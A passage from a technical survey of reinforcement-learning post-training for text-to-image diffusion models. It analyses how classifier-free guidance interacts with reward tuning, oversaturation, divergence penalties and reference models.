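Consider one noisy image and a direction in which changing the velocity makes the finished picture more saturated. Let g_s be the original conditional contrast along that direction. Let a_c and a_0 be the amounts that tuning has added to the conditional and null branches. Compared with the original model without guidance, the total push towards saturation is

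a_c + (w − 1)·(g_s + a_c − a_0)

The table uses g_s = 0.2 and a_c = 0.3, in arbitrary units:

| Model | w = 1 | w = 4.5 | w = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Bias in the conditional branch only | 0.30 | 2.05 | 3.30 |
| Half as much bias in the null branch | 0.30 | 1.53 | 2.40 |
| Equal bias in both branches | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

All three tuned models look equally saturated without guidance. At w = 4.5, tuning adds 1.35 to the original model's push toward saturation if it has changed only the conditional branch, but 0.30, the same as without guidance, if it has changed both branches equally. Whether the effective coefficient β/w applies also depends on how the change differs between the branches.

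A learned increase in contrast behaves slightly differently because it multiplies the picture instead of adding a fixed amount. If tuning makes both clean estimates 10% stronger, the guided estimate also becomes 10% stronger at any w. If tuning makes only the conditional estimate 10% stronger, guidance at w = 4.5 adds 45% of the original D_c to the guided estimate.

By the earlier argument about prompt-specific rewards, guidance should tend to amplify a colour bias less if the bias comes from a reward that ignores the prompt, such as the aesthetic score. But if training never runs the null branch, the bias reaches that branch only through the shared weights and may be weaker there, so guidance could still amplify it. Conversely, HPSv2 takes the prompt as input, but its bias towards bright images may be much the same for every prompt and so may spread to both branches, which would reduce the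 amplification.

The formula also predicts the effect of changing w after training. Suppose only the conditional branch is biased. A model tuned without guidance then shows 4.5 times the learned push at w = 4.5. If the model was tuned at w = 4.5, the reward model already scored the amplified images. Raising w to 7 then makes the push 1.56 times as large as in training, and turning guidance off reduces it to 22% of its size in training.

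These figures are for a single noisy image. Later sampling steps can preserve or partly undo the push, so the saturation of finished images need not follow the same ratios.

### Runs with and without guidance

In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) tuned SD3.5-Medium both with and without guidance. Their method generates two images from the same starting noise, with small random differences along the way. It then shifts the velocities along both paths in the direction from the lower-scoring image to the higher-scoring one. The main reward combined PickScore with a vision-language model's score for whether each image matched its caption.

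Without guidance or a KL penalty, the method learned faster than Flow-GRPO. On OneIG-Bench, a separate test of prompt alignment, it reached 82.1 after 200 epochs, against 71.1 for Flow-GRPO. Its best score was 84.3, and Flow-GRPO's was 79.6.

The team then repeated the tuning and evaluation for both methods at w = 1, 2 and 4.5, using guided velocities throughout. Before tuning, guidance strongly affected prompt alignment, preference scores and diversity. These differences shrank during training, but higher guidance still improved alignment and preference scores and reduced diversity with both methods.

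Judging by the images, tuning can replace much of what guidance provides. McAllister and colleagues compared the tuned model without guidance to the untuned model with guidance at matched diversity, and the tuned model's images were considerably more detailed. Tuning with guidance on had a limited effect, mainly adding some background detail. They judged that guidance after tuning mostly reduced diversity and introduced a characteristic high-contrast look.

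The high-contrast look is consistent with amplification but does not establish it. Each guided model had its own training run, so its weights differed from those of the unguided model. Guidance also increases contrast in the untuned model, so the look could be the ordinary effect of guidance rather than amplification of anything learned from the reward.

The same study offers the best evidence that saturation can arise without guidance. The team judged that image quality in the unguided runs peaked at around 200 epochs. With much longer training, the colours became steadily more saturated and diversity fell. PickScore began to drop once the colours were extreme, so it did not reward the final stage of saturation. The vision-language score may have rewarded it, or the colours may have drifted because neither score penalised them enough.

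The training algorithm also mattered. Flow-GRPO instead developed grid-like patterns and abrupt changes of style, and strong stripes at epoch 830 had vanished by epoch 835. Within the new method, changing how training distributed its random perturbations and updates over the denoising steps could make images too dark or overexposed. All of these variants used the same reward and no guidance, so the reward and guidance do not fully determine how saturated a tuned model becomes.

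The team also tested a KL penalty with β = 0.04 and no guidance. They implemented it as the squared distance between the tuned and original velocities, so it was a conditional penalty. It preserved more diversity but somewhat lowered alignment and preference scores. The trade-off was similar for both methods, although the new method would have needed a smaller β to reach its best balance. These results cover only alignment, preference and diversity, so they don't show whether the penalty would have prevented the oversaturation.

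### Separating the reward's effect from guidance

The cleanest test would keep a tuned model's weights fixed and change only w at sampling. Existing experiments come close, but they measure rewards and not colour:

| Experiment | Guidance scales at sampling | Main limitation for this question |
|---|---|---|
| GuidanceNFT, on models tuned without guidance | 1 and 4 | Reports rewards, not saturation |
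| Zhu and colleagues, on a GenEval-tuned model | 1, 1.5 and 3 | Reports rewards, not saturation |
| Kim and Sim, on four generators | One default per generator, from 3.5 to 7.5 | No change of scale |
| McAllister and colleagues | 1, 2 and 4.5 | Retrains the model at each scale |

In the GuidanceNFT experiments, Liu and colleagues found that adding guidance to a model tuned for text rendering made the text less legible. Adding it to a model tuned on a mixture of preference and alignment rewards sometimes disrupted the images' content. Both results indicate that guidance can interact badly with tuning, but neither shows that saturation is the cause. Zhu and colleagues' ImageReward scores rose with w, but this result is also ambiguous because ImageReward is biased towards strong guidance.

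A sceptic could therefore argue that the reward alone causes the saturation in tuned models, and that guidance only adds what it would add to any model. The long unguided runs by McAllister and colleagues support the first half of this argument. To test the second half, a researcher would sample the original and tuned models at several values of w, with the same prompts and starting noise, and measure saturation directly. The quantity of interest is how the gap between the two models changes:

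(tuned at w − original at w) − (tuned at 1 − original at 1)

If the effects of guidance and tuning add, this quantity is zero. If guidance amplifies a bias in the conditional branch, it is positive and grows with w. In the earlier numerical example, the gap between the models would grow from 0.30 to 1.35 at w = 4.5.

Two effects complicate the interpretation. Pixel values have a maximum, so strong guidance may fully saturate both models' images and hide a difference between them; moderate scales would be more informative. The absolute gap in contrast would also widen with guidance if tuning had raised contrast by the same factor in the conditional and unconditional branches, because that factor would apply to a higher-contrast image. Comparing the ratio of the two models' contrast as well as the difference would identify this case, since the ratio would stay the same as guidance increased.

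A zero result could mean either that both branches learned the same bias from the reward or that the finished images don't follow the single-step formula. Replacing the tuned null branch with the original one would help distinguish these explanations. If both branches had learned the same bias, saturation should then grow faster with w, because the null branch would no longer cancel the conditional branch's bias.

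Guidance can also damage a model during training even when there is no reward. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (2025) repeatedly trained Stable Diffusion on its own guided images, giving every image the same advantage so that none counted as better than another. Runs at w = 2 and w = 4 both broke down after a few hundred epochs. The paper attributes this to guidance artifacts, such as blur or oversaturation, that grew with each round of training.

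This could follow from the guidance formula. Suppose one round teaches the conditional branch to reproduce the guided prediction exactly, while the null branch stays the same. Applying guidance at w again then gives an effective scale of w², and after five such rounds at w = 2 the scale would be 64. Actual updates are much smaller but go in the same direction. Saturation that appears during guided training therefore does not prove that the reward favours it. A control run with equal advantages would show how much of it the guided training loop produces by itself.

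### Whether the remedies help tuned models

Sadat and colleagues, Song and Lai, and Saini and colleagues tested their methods on pretrained or distilled generators, so we can only infer how the methods would affect reward-tuned models. Based on the formulas, APG would likely remove the amplification but not the original bias. If tuning increased the contrast of the conditional estimate by 10% and left the null estimate unchanged, the extra contrast would point along D_c. Removing the parallel part of the guidance update would then prevent guidance from multiplying the extra contrast, but the 10% increase in the conditional estimate would remain.

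Other learned biases would be harder to remove. A colour tint adds similar values across the picture and may not point along D_c, so guidance could still amplify much of it. LF-CFG might reduce a tint, which is a broad change, but it leaves fine texture untouched. None of these methods can repair the unguided images from McAllister and colleagues' long runs, because at w = 1 there is no guidance update to correct.

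Adapter scaling, which Jena and colleagues examine, can also weaken the tuning after training. It multiplies the learned LoRA weights by a number between zero and one. For small changes, this scales the changes in both branches by about the same number. If only the conditional branch has changed, scaling the adapter by 1/w, or 0.22 at w = 4.5, returns the guided change to its unguided size. But it also weakens everything else the model learned in tuning, including any improvement in counting or text.

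Jena and colleagues propose a more selective alternative, using the original model early in sampling and shifting towards the tuned one later. In their user study, this improved both quality and diversity over the fully tuned model. It could also keep a learned colour bias out of the early steps, where guidance overshoots most in the one-dimensional example. Excess texture might survive, because the tuned model is still used in the late steps, which add fine detail.

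Any test of these remedies needs to measure colour directly, because preference scores can mislead. *Guidance Matters* found that APG scored below ordinary guidance on common preference metrics, and attributed this to the metrics' bias towards saturated images. Saini and colleagues got mixed results on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where APG raised ImageReward from 1.053 to 1.075 but slightly lowered HPSv2, from 0.2941 to 0.2935. A remedy that reduces saturation could therefore make a tuned model appear worse, especially when the evaluation uses the same reward model that caused the saturation.

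## Why some pipelines train without guidance

Training without guidance roughly halves the computation per denoising step, and the results on the rewards used in training are as good as with guidance. Developers who drop guidance also say that training is steadier and that the model learns to do without it, but the evidence for both claims is mixed. A model tuned without guidance on a single reward can end up worse than the original guided model on almost everything else. Training without guidance also gives the divergence a single meaning, but this advantage is inferred from the formulas, and none of the developers below gives it as a reason.

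### Cost and branching

Training without guidance takes one pass through the network at each step instead of two. This saves compute in the rollouts, the update and the reference model's predictions for the divergence penalty.

In *UniGRPO*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue for training without guidance because of this extra computation. They tune Bagel, a model that writes a plan for each picture before generating it, and they use the finished image's score to train both the writing and the image generation. Each image takes 25 denoising steps, of which three add noise and receive gradients. With one update per image, this takes 25 passes for the rollout, three for the update and three for the reference model, or 31 in total. Guidance would double this to 62.

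Guidance takes more computation as the number of conditions grows. An editing model follows both a source picture and an instruction, so guidance needs at least three predictions per step, which would bring the total to 93. In a conversation with several rounds of text and images, the sampler would also have to keep extra versions of the history with different conditions removed. Without guidance there is only one history, which Liu and colleagues call a linear, unbranched rollout.

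UniGRPO also states that branching severely complicates gradient estimation. That seems overstated for a single image, since the guided pipelines described earlier handle branching by either sending gradients through both branches or training only one. The claim is more plausible for long conversations, but UniGRPO's experiments cover a single round.

Other developers also give practical reasons for training without guidance. VeRL-Omni's page on Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO includes an example that trains all of Qwen-Image's weights on four H200 GPUs without guidance, with a warning that guidance needs more. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tune video models that predict how a scene changes as a robot acts. They often switch guidance off at resolutions of 640 × 820 and above to speed up the rollouts.

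Zheng and colleagues, who developed DiffusionNFT, object to the complexity of guidance as well as the extra computation. Guidance combines a conditional and an unconditional model, so tuning through it means optimising two models at once. In practice, the two are branches of one network, so an update meant for one also changes the other.

Training without guidance takes less compute per step, but this does not help if training needs many more steps, and an unguided model starts from a much lower score (0.24 on GenEval for SD3.5-Medium, against 0.63 with guidance). A low starting score matters most when the reward is all or nothing. Flow-GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of 24 images, so it learns nothing from a group in which every image fails. About 8% of groups fail completely if the model succeeds on a prompt 10% of the time, rising to 62% if it succeeds 2% of the time.

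Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT both give partial credit for GenEval and text rendering, which reduces this problem enough that the weak start is not much of an obstacle.

### How DiffusionNFT does without guidance

DiffusionNFT learns from the contrast between good and bad images. For each prompt, it generates a group of images and converts each image's score into a number r between 0 and 1, which it treats as the probability that the image belongs to a "good" set. An image with the group's average score gets 0.5, and higher-scoring images get more.

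It then mixes each finished image with fresh noise, as in ordinary training, so the correct velocity v is known. Let v_old be the prediction of the copy that generated the images, and v_θ that of the model in training. DiffusionNFT forms two further predictions from them:

v⁺ = (1 − β)·v_old + β·v_θ

v⁻ = (1 + β)·v_old − β·v_θ

and minimises

r·‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r)·‖v⁻ − v‖²

This β is not the KL coefficient. The two predictions lie on opposite sides of v_old at equal distances. Training on a good image therefore moves v_θ towards that image's velocity, a bad image moves it away, and an average one initially does neither.

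Zheng and colleagues prove that the ideal solution is

v_old + (2/β)·α·(v_good − v_old)

Here v_good is the average velocity over the good images, and α is the probability that the noisy image came from a good one. If α is 0.5 and β is 1, the solution is v_good. At β = 0.1, the other value they use, the solution is ten times as far from v_old in the same direction. Both halves of the loss are necessary. When they removed the term for bad images, the reward collapsed almost at once.

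The solution has the same form as guidance, a prediction plus a scaled difference between two predictions. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe guidance as an offline form of reinforcement, with the conditional branch as the positive signal and the null branch as the negative one. In guidance, that difference is fixed by pretraining, whereas DiffusionNFT computes a new one from new reward scores in every iteration and trains it into the weights. They therefore consider guidance redundant, drop it, and start from the conditional branch alone.

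Guidance pushes images towards whatever distinguishes images with this prompt from images in general, while DiffusionNFT pushes them towards whatever the reward model scores highly. The analogy is therefore limited, and DiffusionNFT can replace guidance only where the reward measures what guidance improves.

The method raised GenEval, the reward it was trained on, from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO with guidance took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. Zheng and colleagues also ran Flow-GRPO without guidance, which helps separate the effect of guidance from that of the algorithm. The table also includes iTDM, a method from *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* (2026) that trains with guidance at w = 4.5. All four runs start from SD3.5-Medium.

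| Method | Guidance | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | Yes | 0.95 | 0.92 | 23.50 |
| Flow-GRPO | No | 0.97 | 0.96 | 23.62 |
| DiffusionNFT | No | 0.98 | 0.97 | 24.03 |
| iTDM | Yes | 0.97 | 0.96 | 24.08 |

The final scores are nearly the same with and without guidance, so neither choice limits how high the trained reward can go.

Most of DiffusionNFT's speed seems to come from its algorithm rather than from training without guidance. The Flow-GRPO model for GenEval trained for 4,000 iterations without guidance and more than 5,000 with it, and the one for text rendering trained for 1,000 and 2,000. The corresponding DiffusionNFT models, also without guidance, trained for 1,000 and 150. These are the lengths of the runs behind the published scores, which the models may have reached earlier, and the guided Flow-GRPO models are the official ones, which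 may differ in other settings. The comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the weak start slows training.

### Stability and final quality

In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) give the most direct evidence that guidance makes training less stable. They train a second copy of the diffusion model as a critic that predicts the finished picture's reward from a noisy image, so that each denoising step can be credited separately. They disabled guidance in their main experiments to save memory and time, and to avoid the instability and saturated colours they associate with it.

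One ablation compared training runs at several guidance scales. Runs at higher scales started with a better reward, but their reward then improved more slowly and fluctuated more. At w = 10 the reward fell late in training. The run at w = 1 was the steadiest and finished with the highest reward.

The result is useful, but w = 10 is far above the usual setting for SD3.5-Medium, and strong guidance damages images even without tuning. The learning rate was also the same in every experiment. Guidance can multiply the effect of a weight change, so a guided run may need smaller steps. The sweep therefore doesn't show whether the guidance scale itself was harmful or the learning rate was too high for it.

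Training can still be unstable without guidance. In the same unguided set-up, DDPO diverged on SD3.5-Medium with both GenEval and text rendering as the reward. Zheng and colleagues found that unguided DiffusionNFT could collapse if the copy of the model that generates the images was updated too quickly, and they had to slow that update further for text rendering. But *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* reports stable guided training once a separate network tracks the velocity of the guided samples, and Liu and colleagues found something similar with GuidanceNFT. So some of the trouble with guidance comes from applying update rules that assume unguided samples.

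A fair comparison of final quality has to evaluate both models in the same way. In an ablation for UniGRPO, Liu and colleagues trained the original Bagel at 512 pixels with and without guidance, then evaluated both versions with guidance. The guided run's images scored higher during training, as expected, but the model trained without guidance did as well or better in the evaluation. The higher scores of guided rollouts therefore did not translate into a better model.

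Li and colleagues found a small advantage for guidance. They trained Kairos3.0-Robot, a video model with 4 billion parameters, using DynDiff-GRPO, which adds more noise to the moving parts of a scene than to the background. The data and resolution were the same in both runs:

| Training | Domain score | Average visual quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidance | 85.07 | 76.34 | 80.71 |
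| With guidance | 85.63 | 76.74 | 81.18 |

The domain score is the percentage of questions about the robot's task that the videos satisfy. With 913 questions, the difference of 0.56 points is about five answers. Guidance improved five of the eight visual measures, mainly those for consistency between frames, and slightly lowered the other three. If Li and colleagues also used guidance when evaluating the guided model, some of its advantage may come from that rather than from training.

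They conclude that guidance helps but is not necessary. Their highest overall score for Kairos3.0-Robot, 81.88, came from a version trained without guidance at a higher resolution and evaluated at an even higher one. This is a good example of how the computation saved on guidance can go into something more valuable.

### Whether tuning absorbs guidance

The Flow-GRPO repository's README recommends training and testing without guidance because, according to Liu and colleagues, reinforcement learning "effectively performs CFG distillation". VeRL-Omni's page repeats this explanation. The repository added unguided training for Stable Diffusion 3 in October 2025. The README's reward curves for this configuration come from runs that also trained on only some of the steps and used a different sampler, so they don't isolate the effect of guidance.

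Taken literally, the claim is too strong. Distillation would make the tuned model's single prediction match the original's guided prediction for every prompt and every quality, so the tuned model would score at least roughly as well as the guided original on metrics not used in training. The single-reward runs by Zheng and colleagues can be used to test this.

For each metric, take the improvement that guidance gives the untuned model as 100%. The table shows how much of it the tuned models reached without guidance:

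| Metric | Flow-GRPO, GenEval only | DiffusionNFT, GenEval only | DiffusionNFT, five rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text rendering | 38% | 51% | 168% |
| PickScore | 69% | 77% | 180% |
| HPSv2.1 | 59% | 63% | 169% |
| Aesthetic score | 9% | 87% | 383% |
| ImageReward | 92% | 88% | 145% |

(Guidance adds only 0.23 to the aesthetic score, so the percentages in that row swing widely.)

Both models trained on GenEval alone stayed below the guided original on every metric in the table. The shortfall is clearest in text rendering, which GenEval does not measure and where the DiffusionNFT model recovered only half of the improvement that guidance provides. The model that scored 0.98 on GenEval is therefore worse in most other respects than SD3.5-Medium with guidance.

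Zheng and colleagues trained the model in the last column on GenEval, text rendering, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and a CLIP score. It beat the guided original on every metric, including the aesthetic score and ImageReward, which it was not trained on. For the first 800 iterations, they used only the preference and CLIP rewards because the unguided images were so poor at the start. A broad set of rewards can evidently replace guidance, at least by these metrics.

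"Absorption" thus fairly describes what happens to the scores when the rewards are broad enough, but it describes the change in velocity poorly. Zheng, Wang and colleagues found that tuning for GenEval changed the velocity in a direction almost perpendicular to that of guidance, so the model seems to reach high scores in a different way than guidance does.

Pictures from unguided runs fit this account. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* argues that guidance is necessary during training because unguided tuning easily loses the context of a scene while the task reward stays high. Liang and colleagues also found that when they trained on GenEval alone, the requested objects were present but backgrounds became simple or disappeared. Adding HPSv2.1 as a second reward brought back richer scenes but only delayed the problem, and they still recommend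 stopping early.

Something other than guidance might also have protected the backgrounds. The Flow-GRPO model tuned for GenEval with guidance scored slightly above the guided original on PickScore, while the one tuned without guidance scored 0.56 below the guided original. But the model tuned with guidance may also have had a stronger divergence penalty, which could explain part of the difference.

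### A divergence with one meaning

At w = 1, guided and conditional divergence are equal, so readers don't need to know which one a paper reports. For a given β, the penalty on a given change in the conditional branch also doesn't depend on how the null branch has changed.

Without guidance, the mismatches between samplers also disappear if the model is exact. A KL measured on noisy training rollouts is then informative about the deterministic sampler that people will use, which may not be the case with guidance.

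These are good reasons to train without guidance if the aim is to control how far training moves a model. UniGRPO comes closest to making this argument because it both removes guidance and changes the divergence penalty. But Liu and colleagues justify the two changes separately, removing guidance to reduce computation and changing the penalty to prevent reward hacking.

Their penalty is the plain squared difference between the two models' velocities:

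‖v_θ − v_ref‖²

The per-step KL multiplies the plain difference by a weight that depends on the time and on the sampler's noise. Liu and colleagues argue that this weight lets the model change a great deal with little penalty where the sampler adds a lot of noise, because the KL is very small there. The plain difference counts a change equally at every step.

The gap can be large even over a few denoising steps. UniGRPO adds noise at three steps chosen from the first five of 25. If the shift in its time schedule follows the usual formula for Stable Diffusion 3, those five steps run from t = 1 to about t = 0.94. The weight in the per-step KL formula is then zero at the first step and about five times as large at the fifth as at the second, so a latent KL would hardly restrain the model as it begins to set the composition.

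Liu and colleagues compared three versions of the training:

| Penalty | What happened |
|---|---|
| None | The validation reward rose and then fell; textures became unnatural and oversaturated |
| Per-step KL | The training reward dropped markedly, but grid-like artifacts appeared by step 250 and the team stopped the run |
| Squared velocity difference | Training stayed stable and textures looked realistic |

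They take the drop in reward as a sign that the KL coefficient was large enough, and conclude that the problem was the form of the penalty. That is reasonable, but it rests on one run at one coefficient, and they judged the textures by eye. A different coefficient might have done better. McAllister and colleagues saw grid-like patterns in unguided Flow-GRPO runs with no penalty, so the KL penalty may have failed to prevent the artifacts rather than caused them.

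The unweighted penalty also makes papers easier to compare because, unlike the per-step KL, it does not depend on the sampler's noise level. At w = 1 it depends only on the models, the noisy images and whether it is summed or averaged over each image. However, it is not a KL divergence, so without the right weights it does not directly bound how much the distribution of finished images has changed.

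### The weak reference model

The main objection to training without guidance is that the unguided reference model produces poor images. A tight divergence penalty keeps the tuned model close to those images and grows with every step towards the quality that guidance used to supply.

A simple calculation shows the conflict. Suppose the reward favours two changes to the conditional velocity. One is 3.5·g, where g is the original conditional contrast, and would reproduce guidance at w = 4.5. The other, h, is a piece of reward hacking at right angles to it. Let the reward fall with the squared distance from 3.5·g + h, and give the penalty a weight λ relative to the reward. With an unguided reference, the best compromise is

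d_c = (3.5·g + h)/(1 + λ)

The penalty shrinks both changes by the same factor, since it has no means of telling them apart:

| Penalty weight λ | Hacking that remains | Effective guidance scale, unguided reference | Effective guidance scale, guided reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.75 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.35 | 4.5 |

With an unguided reference, a penalty that removes 80% of the hacking also removes 80% of the useful change. If the reference is guided at w = 4.5, the penalty is centred on 3.5·g and shrinks only the hacking.

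The problem is worse for qualities that the reward ignores, because the penalty is the only consistent influence on them and it pulls them towards the reference model's level. This protects realism if the reference is guided, but an unguided reference only keeps realism near the poor level of unguided images.

Several results fit the objection. In the video experiment by Choi and colleagues, a guided reference improved the match between video and prompt, but an unguided one did not. Z-Image's quality scores fell when Zheng, Wang and colleagues increased the penalty. Liang and colleagues, who trained without guidance, found that a KL penalty mainly slowed reward hacking. Runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking at the same reward.

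That last finding contradicts Liu and colleagues, who argued that the penalty in Flow-GRPO does more than early stopping would. The reference may explain part of the disagreement. Flow-GRPO's original penalty almost certainly pulled towards guided predictions, so it could preserve good images while the reward rose. In the calculation above, a larger λ and an earlier stop both leave the model on the straight line between the unguided original and 3.5·g + h. But the two teams also used different algorithms and judged hacking differently, and nobody has run the same experiment with both references.

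Some evidence goes against this objection. UniGRPO's velocity penalty pulled the model towards an unguided reference, and the model still produced realistic textures. McAllister and colleagues' unguided penalty preserved diversity, though it lowered alignment and preference scores. A light penalty may prevent the extreme changes that ruin an image while allowing the moderate ones that improve it. The objection is strongest when the penalty is heavy and the original model depended a lot on guidance.

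Developers have found ways around this problem, and each changes what the divergence means. DiffusionNFT's published algorithm has no penalty for moving away from the original model. It limits each update by making the copy that generates the images follow the trained model slowly. The loss therefore doesn't pull the trained model back towards the weak original, but it doesn't limit the total drift either.

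Li and colleagues keep a penalty in DynDiff-GRPO but measure it from the version of the model that generated the current batch. They cache that version's predictions during the rollout, which avoids the memory and extra pass that a frozen reference would need. The reference improves along with the model, so the penalty measures how fast the model is changing rather than how far it has moved from the original. If each of 100 batches moves the velocity by the same small amount in the same direction, the squared distance from the original is 10,000 times that of a single batch, but the sum of the recorded penalties is only 100 times the penalty for a single batch.

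The remaining option is to guide the reference and leave the tuned model unguided, as Zhu and colleagues do. This removes the conflict but requires an extra pass through the reference model. The divergence also no longer has a single meaning, because it starts above zero and again depends on w.

### Switching guidance back on

Users can still apply guidance when sampling from a model trained without it, and may do so out of habit. Sampling then requires a second forward pass at every step again, and most of the questions that unguided training had settled return, including how far the null branch moved during training.

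Guidance may also be applied twice, once through the tuned weights and again at sampling. Suppose reward tuning has moved the conditional prediction by k·g. If the null branch has not moved, sampling at w gives an effective scale of w·(1 + k). In the calculation above with λ = 1, k is 1.75, so setting w to 4.5 gives an effective scale of about 12.4, and restoring the original strength would require a w of about 1.6. If the null branch has also moved by k·g, the effective scale at w = 4.5 is w + k, or 6.25, which is still higher than intended.

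The results differ on how much harm this does. Zheng and colleagues noticed that training DiffusionNFT's text-rendering model only on text impaired everything else, so they turned guidance on to measure the other seven metrics. Even with guidance, the model scored below the untuned, guided SD3.5-Medium on all seven, including GenEval (0.54 versus 0.63) and ImageReward (0.37 versus 0.85). In the GuidanceNFT experiments, guidance also lowered the rewards that the models had been trained on.

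UniGRPO's ablation suggests the opposite, since the model trained without guidance did at least as well as the one trained with it when both were evaluated with guidance. Bagel may have absorbed less guidance when trained without it, or its conditional and unconditional branches may have changed together. The published curves show only rewards, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

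One possible remedy is to train the null branch too. Zheng, Wang and colleagues did this for a comparison model in their experiments on Z-Image. They randomly blanked the prompt in some samples during the reward update, then sampled with guidance. Both branches then learn from the reward, which should bring their changes closer together and reduce the amplification. But guidance again adds computation to every sampling step, and the model's divergence again depends on w.

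## Whether the direction of change matters more than its size

A divergence penalty limits how far tuning moves a model, whatever the direction. Zheng, Wang and colleagues argue that the direction matters more than the distance. They think the tuned model should keep some movement in the direction that guidance pushes, which a penalty on distance does not ensure. Their training method, based on this idea, gave much better quality scores on the image generator Z-Image than heavier KL penalties did.

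The results are good evidence against relying on a penalty for distance from the unguided original model. They are weaker evidence that direction matters more than size, because the measure of direction tracks image quality poorly and the comparisons omit an obvious alternative, a penalty for distance from the guided original.

### The projection coefficient

Let d_c again be the change that tuning makes to the conditional velocity, and g the reference model's conditional contrast. The projection coefficient is

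α = ⟨d_c, g⟩ / ‖g‖² = (‖d_c‖ / ‖g‖)·cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two. It gives the part of the change that lies along g, in units of g. The original model with guidance at scale w has α = w − 1, so a tuned model with coefficient α contains as much of the guidance direction as the original does at w = 1 + α.

Suppose a prediction has only two numbers and g = (2, 0). Three changes of the same length then give different coefficients:

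| Change d_c | Squared length | α | Equivalent guidance scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

A conditional penalty treats all three alike. A heavier penalty shortens the change, so the last row might become (−0.3, 0.4), with α = −0.15. In this simple picture, the penalty can bring a negative coefficient closer to zero but can't make it positive.

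Zheng and colleagues measure α on images from the original model, re-noised to a range of times, and average it over times and prompts. Dividing by ‖g‖² at each time gives extra weight to times when the contrast is small. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the contrast in the velocity at t = 0.1 is about an eighth of its size at t = 0.5, so the same movement along g counts eight times as much at t = 0.1. The average α can therefore be negative even when the total movement along g is positive.

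### Rotating the learned change

To test whether the guidance direction carries useful information, Zheng and colleagues used a Z-Image model trained for 360 steps with DiffusionNFT on GenEval. At each of 30 denoising steps, they kept the length of the learned change but rotated it to a fixed angle from g. They tried seven angles from 0 to 180 degrees, with the same starting noise for each prompt.

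The original change was nearly perpendicular to g, at about 93.5 degrees. Rotating it towards g made images clearer and closer to their prompts, while rotating it away quickly damaged both qualities and often produced the wrong content or no usable image. Every rotation lowered the GenEval reward, so the original direction gave the highest reward but not the best image quality.

The experiment is less telling than it looks, because some of these rotations amount to ordinary guidance. At 0 degrees, nothing of the learned change survives except its length, and the sampler is simply running the original model with guidance. A rough estimate gives the scale. The average α at the end of GenEval training was −0.173, and the cosine of 93.5 degrees is −0.061, so the learned change was about 2.8 times as long as g. The rotations then correspond to these settings:

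| Angle to g | Equivalent guidance scale | Share of the length at right angles to g |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3.8 | 0% |
| 60° | 2.4 | 87% |
| 90° | 1.0 | 100% |
| 120° | −0.4 | 87% |
| 180° | −1.8 | 0% |

Guidance improves Z-Image, so better images at 0 degrees are expected. Failures at 120 degrees and beyond are also expected, because the scale is negative there and the sampler steers away from the prompt. The intermediate angles are more interesting, since most of the change learned from the reward remains at 60 degrees. But because the length is fixed, adding guidance also removes some of the learned change, and either the addition or the removal could have lowered the reward. A cleaner test would add different amounts of g and leave the rest of the change alone.

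An angle of 93.5 degrees is also close to the angle between two unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions. The change from reward training was therefore mostly unrelated to the guidance direction and slightly opposed to it. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) examines eight publicly released reward-tuned models and finds that adding constant vectors to the original network's internal activations recovers most of the reward gain. This may explain the angle. If reward training mainly teaches a constant shift, there is little reason to expect that shift to follow the guidance direction, which changes with every prompt. However, a constant shift inside the network need not produce a constant change in velocity, and the finding concerns reward, not image quality.

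### What a heavier penalty did

Zheng and colleagues raised the KL coefficient from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ and 10⁻² under four rewards: GenEval, PickScore, HPSv2.1, and a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIP. They measured sharpness by Laplacian variance, which is high when brightness changes abruptly between neighbouring pixels. They measured prompt alignment with DPG-Bench, a set of long, detailed prompts.

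Quality did not improve steadily. With GenEval as the reward, sharpness fell from 208 to 108 and then rose to 331, while alignment rose from 79.8 to 83.3. Alignment also rose under HPSv2.1 but was flat or slightly lower under the other two rewards. The heaviest penalty lowered the reward by 1% to 7% in every setting except GenEval.

Two other quality scores, both computed with learned models, show a clearer pattern. CLIP-IQA rates sharpness here, and MANIQA rates general quality. Untuned Z-Image without guidance scores 0.62 on CLIP-IQA and 0.35 on MANIQA.

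| Trained reward | CLIP-IQA, KL 10⁻⁴ | CLIP-IQA, KL 10⁻² | MANIQA, KL 10⁻⁴ | MANIQA, KL 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| PickScore | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Mixture | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The heavier penalty brought MANIQA back to the unguided model's 0.35 in three of the four settings, and close to it in the fourth. CLIP-IQA also fell to about the unguided level or below. Zheng and colleagues conclude that limiting the size of the change is not enough, but these numbers also fit the earlier explanation that the penalty pulls the model towards a weak reference.

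### Conditional Contrast Regularization

Their remedy, Conditional Contrast Regularization (CCR), adds a push along the guidance direction to DiffusionNFT's loss. Each training step works as follows:

1. Mix a rollout image with noise, as DiffusionNFT does, and let the model in training predict the velocity. Convert this into a clean estimate, x̂.
2. Add fresh noise to the clean estimate, up to a randomly chosen level s.
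3. Run the frozen reference model on the result, once with the prompt and once with an empty one. Convert both predictions into clean estimates and subtract the second from the first.
4. Rescale the difference to a standard length, giving a correction δ.
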